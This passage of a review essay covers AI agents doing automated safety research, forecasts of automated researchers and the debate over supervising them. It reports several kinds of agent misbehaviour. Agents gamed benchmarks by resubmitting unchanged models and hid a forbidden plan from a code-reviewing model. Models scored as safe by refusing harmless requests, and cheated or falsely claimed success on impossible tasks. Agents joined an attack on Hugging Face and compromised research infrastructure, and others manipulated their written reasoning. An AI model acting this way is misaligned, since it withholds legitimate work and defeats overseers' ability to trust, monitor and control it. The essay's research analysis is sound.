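Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was close to zero for all three teams.

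A model can also score well on a single benchmark for harmful requests by refusing everything. On one of the three, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for methods that passed. One of the models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. A team that looked only at the benchmark might have chosen a nearly useless model as the safest.

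Using several benchmarks did not stop the agents from cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed its code. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. The reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could have missed tricks that a different reviewer would have caught.

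### Ideas from 28 safety researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the study's team then implemented and tested. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. The difference was smaller for deception, where human ideas closed more than half of the gap.

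Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck.

The scoring rule penalized untested ideas especially heavily, because failing to improve one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. Every human idea for social bias scored zero, but the agents also needed 6.7 hours to find a method for it that scored above zero and passed the capability check. Across the seven failures, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. The agents' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from testing and revising their methods. An expert with the same GPU and two days of feedback might have scored much higher than these 30 proposals did.

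The agents would still be attractive to a laboratory because they are cheap. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost $128 in model fees, or about $4 an hour for each agent, plus the GPU time. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a human idea made a good starting point. They ran 30 teams of agents that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, where different starting suggestions helped considerably, but those suggestions were vague, while the human ideas were complete methods. The later agents also used a newer model and had a literature survey. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents in one team a different human idea each, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

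### Larger models

Anthropic also ran two experiments with larger models and a more ambitious goal. In each, 12 agents had a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. One model had 32 billion weights and the other had 72 billion. Each agent had eight H100s, so about 16,000 GPU-hours were available per experiment. The average audit rating improved from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one.

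Both models were still far from a rating of 1. The agents found methods with much better safety scores, but these usually made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Of the 73 rejected versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 were rejected at least partly for this reason. The agents were also trying to improve the audit score itself, so this audit is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models.

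In a third experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The agent worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts. Training on its best dataset, which contained only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

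This result is the most relevant to how a company might use such agents, because a weaker model helped to improve a stronger one. But the agent optimized the audit score directly and kept its best attempt, while Anthropic's own training had to prepare the model for far more than ten failures. The early version had also already received some safety training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last if the model later went through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as a commercial model might.

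No one outside Anthropic appears to have replicated either study yet. Wen and colleagues released their code and datasets, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses their environment to study how one agent can influence another through a shared forum. But its experiments rely on stored scores, so they do not test whether agents would reach 0.97 again.

### Interpretability

Agents' results in interpretability are more mixed. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had to search 131,072 features of a small Google model for the one that best represented a given concept, such as text in Portuguese. The agent wrote its own test sentences and saw which features responded. A good test would include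 English sentences about Portuguese, to rule out features that respond to the topic rather than the language.

Tan and colleagues compared the features the agents chose with features experts selected. The best agent's features responded more strongly to a text with the concept than to one without it about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the experts' features. The agents did much worse when the researchers amplified the chosen feature to see whether it would push the model's writing towards the concept. On a scale from 0 to 4, the experts' features increased the presence of the concept by 2.3 points, and the best agent's by 1.3.

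The search tool showed the agents which features responded to a text, but not the effect of amplifying a feature. The agents therefore did best on what they could measure, as in many tests of ordinary research engineering, though they often misread the measurements. Most of the concepts, such as tax filings and job postings, have nothing to do with safety. Finding a feature is also only one step in working out whether a model is hiding something.

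Explanations of how a model performs a whole task are harder to score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a test that compares an agent system's explanations with those from six published studies. This is practical, but an agent may have seen the published explanations in training, and it cannot get credit for a correct explanation that the researchers missed.

### Who chooses what to measure

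In both of Anthropic's studies, people decided what the agents should improve and how to score it. Before the agents started, Chen and colleagues chose target models with plenty of room for improvement and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark. They checked that the labels were correct and that the benchmark provoked the intended misbehaviour, not just confusion about the question.

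Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over proposing and testing methods. There is little evidence that agents can design evaluations well, and METR's researchers did not find the ones that models designed for them useful. Chen and colleagues mention a system that could turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, but they leave it to future work.

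Agents would have no score to improve for a new kind of failure until somebody noticed the failure and built a benchmark for it. For some safety questions, people may not be able to build a reliable score, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns about using agents for such work.

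## Estimating when agents could do useful safety research

An agent is useful to a safety researcher if it saves the researcher more time than checking its work takes. It can meet this standard long before it matches an expert. It can even fail most of the time, as long as the researcher spots the failures quickly.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Suppose a task takes a researcher *T* hours, and an agent succeeds at it with probability *p*. The researcher gives the task to the agent, spends *c* hours checking the result, and does the task personally if the agent has failed. On average this takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours, compared with *T* hours without the agent. Delegating therefore saves time if

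*c* < *pT*

OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October. At these rates, delegating saves time on average only if checking takes less than 2.1 hours for a six-hour task (0.35 × 6) or 1.4 hours for a three-hour task (0.46 × 3). At the March rates of 13% and 23%, the limits were 47 and 41 minutes. A researcher who needs an hour to check a six-hour task would have lost time by delegating it in March but saved about an hour in October.

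The checking time should include the time spent writing instructions. A laboratory that pays $150 for an hour of work should also count every $150 in agent fees as another hour. But the formula ignores the usable code that a failed attempt often leaves, and the time a person can sometimes save by rescuing a struggling agent instead of starting again.

It also assumes that the researcher catches every failure. Let *m* be the share of failures that the researcher misses, and *D* the hours that each missed failure eventually costs, including the time to redo the task. Delegating then saves time if

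*c* < *pT* − (1 − *p*)*m*(*D* − *T*)

For a six-hour task at a 35% success rate, even a few missed failures make a large difference:

| Share of failures missed | Cost of each missed failure | Limit on checking time |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.1 hours |
| 10% | 20 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 5% | 40 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 10% | 40 hours | None: delegating loses time even if checking is free |

Forty hours is a modest estimate of the work lost to a false result, since a colleague could easily spend a week building on it. A false result about safety could do far more damage. If it led a laboratory to release an unsafe model and the damage was equivalent to 10,000 hours of work, the agent would be worth using only if the researcher missed no more than about 3 in every 10,000 failures. More thorough checking reduces *m* but increases *c*. People make undetected mistakes too, so a fair comparison would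 count only the agent's additional mistakes against it.

### Hours, measurable projects and open questions

Agents could help safety researchers with tasks that take hours, with whole projects that have a measurable goal, and with projects that start from an open question. The evidence is good for the hours-long tasks, conditional for the measurable projects, and poor for the open-ended ones.

A researcher who delegates a task of a few hours still runs the project and can usually see quickly whether the result works. In OpenAI's September report, staff say agents are particularly good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred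 the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. These are the opinions of OpenAI employees, some of whom also complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. Still, safety researchers' experiments break in the same ways, so agents probably already save them time on fixing them.

The evidence for delegating a whole project with a measurable goal comes mainly from Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers. Agents can do this work if people first build a good way to score it. That can be an efficient use of human time. If a researcher spends 40 hours building an evaluation and agents use it to test 150 methods, that is 16 minutes of human work per method.

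However, Chen and colleagues note that researchers need to adjust benchmarks for each model, because tasks get easier as models become more capable. They checked for side effects on only three abilities, so the agents' methods may have damaged others.

Current evidence does not support delegating whole projects with an open question to agents. Agents in the shadow evaluations ran their experiments competently but drew conclusions that the original researchers rejected. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A low success rate also leaves little time for checking. If an agent had a 5% chance of answering a question that takes a person a month of work (167 hours), the researcher could spend at most about eight hours checking the answer for delegation to save time on average. The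 experts who graded the shadow evaluations could find the flaws partly because they had already spent months on the same questions.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

A month of work, or 167 hours, is a reasonable stand-in for a small research project. If an agent's time horizon is *h* hours and doubles every *d* days, it will reach 167 hours after *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(167 / *h*) days. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the horizon needs to double 3.8 times. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours in May 2026, which leaves 5.8 doublings.

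| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, 12 hours in February 2026 | 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 |
| 50% horizon, 12 hours in February 2026 | 131 days (trend since 2023) | June 2027 |
| 50% horizon, 12 hours in February 2026 | 196 days (trend since 2019) | February 2028 |
| 80% horizon, 3.1 hours in May 2026 | 4 months | April 2028 |
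| 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks, 2.2 hours in October 2026 | 5 months | May 2029 |

The four-month doubling time is Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland's estimate of 4.5 months would move the April 2028 date to July 2028. The last row uses the rough horizons calculated earlier from OpenAI's success rates.

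These dates are all imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the lower end would give November 2027 and the upper end July 2026, which has already passed without any sign of agents that can do a month of research.

An agent that succeeds only half the time could still be useful on a month-long task if the researcher can check the result in no more than 83 hours. The check would also have to be reliable, because a researcher who builds on a false result may lose much more than a month.

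### Why the dates could be wrong

The dates could be too early because real research is messier than METR's tasks. Agents' results on OpenAI's own tasks put the milestone about two years later than METR's trend since 2023 does. Even the May 2029 date assumes that success half the time is enough. The 80% horizon that Naam estimates for OpenAI's tasks has grown too slowly to extrapolate to a sensible date. An agent could also reach a 167-hour horizon on well-defined tasks and still be unable to answer an open question.

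Growth could also slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growth in computing power, which shortages of electricity or capital may limit. Governments or companies could also slow development deliberately, though a partial restriction may have less effect than expected. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the GPU time it gave them fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

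The dates could be too late because they assume a constant doubling time, while AI may be speeding up its own development. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days, the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours in April 2027 instead of June. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress at Anthropic. METR also learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, so measurements of public models may be months behind the models that the company's own researchers use.

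Researchers can also use agents on a month-long project before any agent can work alone for a month, by dividing the project into 28 six-hour tasks and checking each one. Without those checks, even an agent with a 98% success rate on each task would complete all 28 only 57% of the time.

### Forecasts of automated research

OpenAI's goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it does not derive that date from a published model. Its previous goal, set about a year in advance, was to have an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI says it met that goal on time, but only OpenAI judged whether it had.

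The AI Futures Project publishes explicit forecasts and has revised them substantially in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

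By November, all the forecasters thought this was likely to happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gain from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
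| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

These five results are not independent evidence, because most of them rely on METR's estimate for Anthropic or on what AI companies and their staff report about themselves. METR's report was also the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

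This relies heavily on one estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure for the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of the 1.4-fold acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3 times. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a result of 1.3 would not have been very surprising.

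Forecasts based on time horizons are also uncertain because nobody knows how long a horizon is long enough, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the 80% horizon starts at 3.1 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in June 2029 and three years around the start of 2030. Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 therefore implies that he expected growth to speed up.

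Progress has been slower than the group predicted in AI 2027, a scenario it published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

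Zvi also takes short timelines seriously but is more cautious about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

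### Whether progress would feed on itself

Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI does a large share of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would then keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They model algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given capability. In their baseline model, progress keeps accelerating if

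*s* + *uv* > 1

Here *s* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency directly changes the rate of further improvements. It is well below 1 in traditional industries, where new ideas become harder to find. A 1% rise in efficiency also makes models *u*% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of improvements by *v*%, so the total effect is *s* + *uv*. If *s* and *u* are both 0.5 and *v* is 0.8, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If *v* is instead 1.2, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

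Applying this to current data, Cunningham and colleagues find that for the feedback to be strong enough, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the current figure is 9%, and rising. Ten more points would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, and 4 times as productive at 15%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but could become so in the near future. Naam is more sceptical and concludes that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong, compared with 1.7 times by Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

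Neither calculation estimates when an automated researcher will arrive. Even if AI did all the research that people now do, progress might not keep accelerating if improvements became harder to find or experiments had to wait for computing power. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he argues against a sudden explosion. Weak feedback would give people more time to use capable agents for safety research before much more powerful systems arrived.

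### The case for supervised agents

Supporters of automated safety research argue that agents can do a lot of checkable work before they are capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI hopes that automated research will help solve alignment. The usual plan starts with an agent that people have good reason to think is not secretly pursuing its own goals. People use it to study and test a slightly more capable successor, then use that successor to study the next one. If each step is small, the current model should be able to do the research needed for the next.

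This approach could also relieve a shortage of people. OpenAI reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through hiring and by moving people from other work. A company cannot sustain that growth for long, but it can add agents as fast as it can pay for them and check their work.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what the experiment shows. Safety research has many fuzzy tasks because developers cannot give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to rely on indirect evidence,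 such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

If people consistently misjudge such evidence, agents that learn from their approval will make the same mistakes, because training would remove only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

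Sound papers could still mislead people if the papers all depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten papers each find a model safe, and each method has a 30% chance of missing a real danger. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption is wrong and causes every paper to miss the danger, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same weights and training.

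Supporters can reply that human research has these weaknesses too, and that they propose to delegate only work that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues partly agree. They expect people to make most of the important judgements in the early stages of automation, and they say that many of the errors agents make now are fairly easy to catch. Checks such as Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks and separate audit can catch them.

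But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can cleanly separate the checkable work from the rest. An agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response. Each choice looks minor, but together they can determine the result. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may rush. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but a mistaken safety verdict could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

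Measuring how many errors reviewers miss could settle part of this dispute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. That would give an estimate of *m*, the term we know least about in the break-even formula. They also propose breaking difficult judgements into easier ones, or training agents on checkable tasks in the hope that their skill carries over. Neither approach has yet solved the problem of combining evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

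### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents can also do harm while they work, however good their research is. METR reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down the system in which those agents ran during training. Such harm is a particular worry in safety research because an agent may need access to the training code and the tests that developers use to catch misbehaviour.

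OpenAI responded by restoring the system with tighter restrictions, expanding its monitoring and pausing some training for two weeks. Supporters can argue that researchers can use an agent without trusting it, provided that it cannot reach anything important and people check its output. The agent can also be weaker than the model it works on, as when Claude Sonnet 5 made safety training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

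Containment depends on people noticing when an agent misbehaves, and that may be getting harder. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable. He says advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or complete tasks without writing anything useful. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace with capability.

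Some people on both sides therefore want more time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Lifland and colleagues want a pause or a much slower pace because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Agents began to do measurable safety projects in 2026, so if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, people will have had only about a year to use less capable agents to prepare for it.
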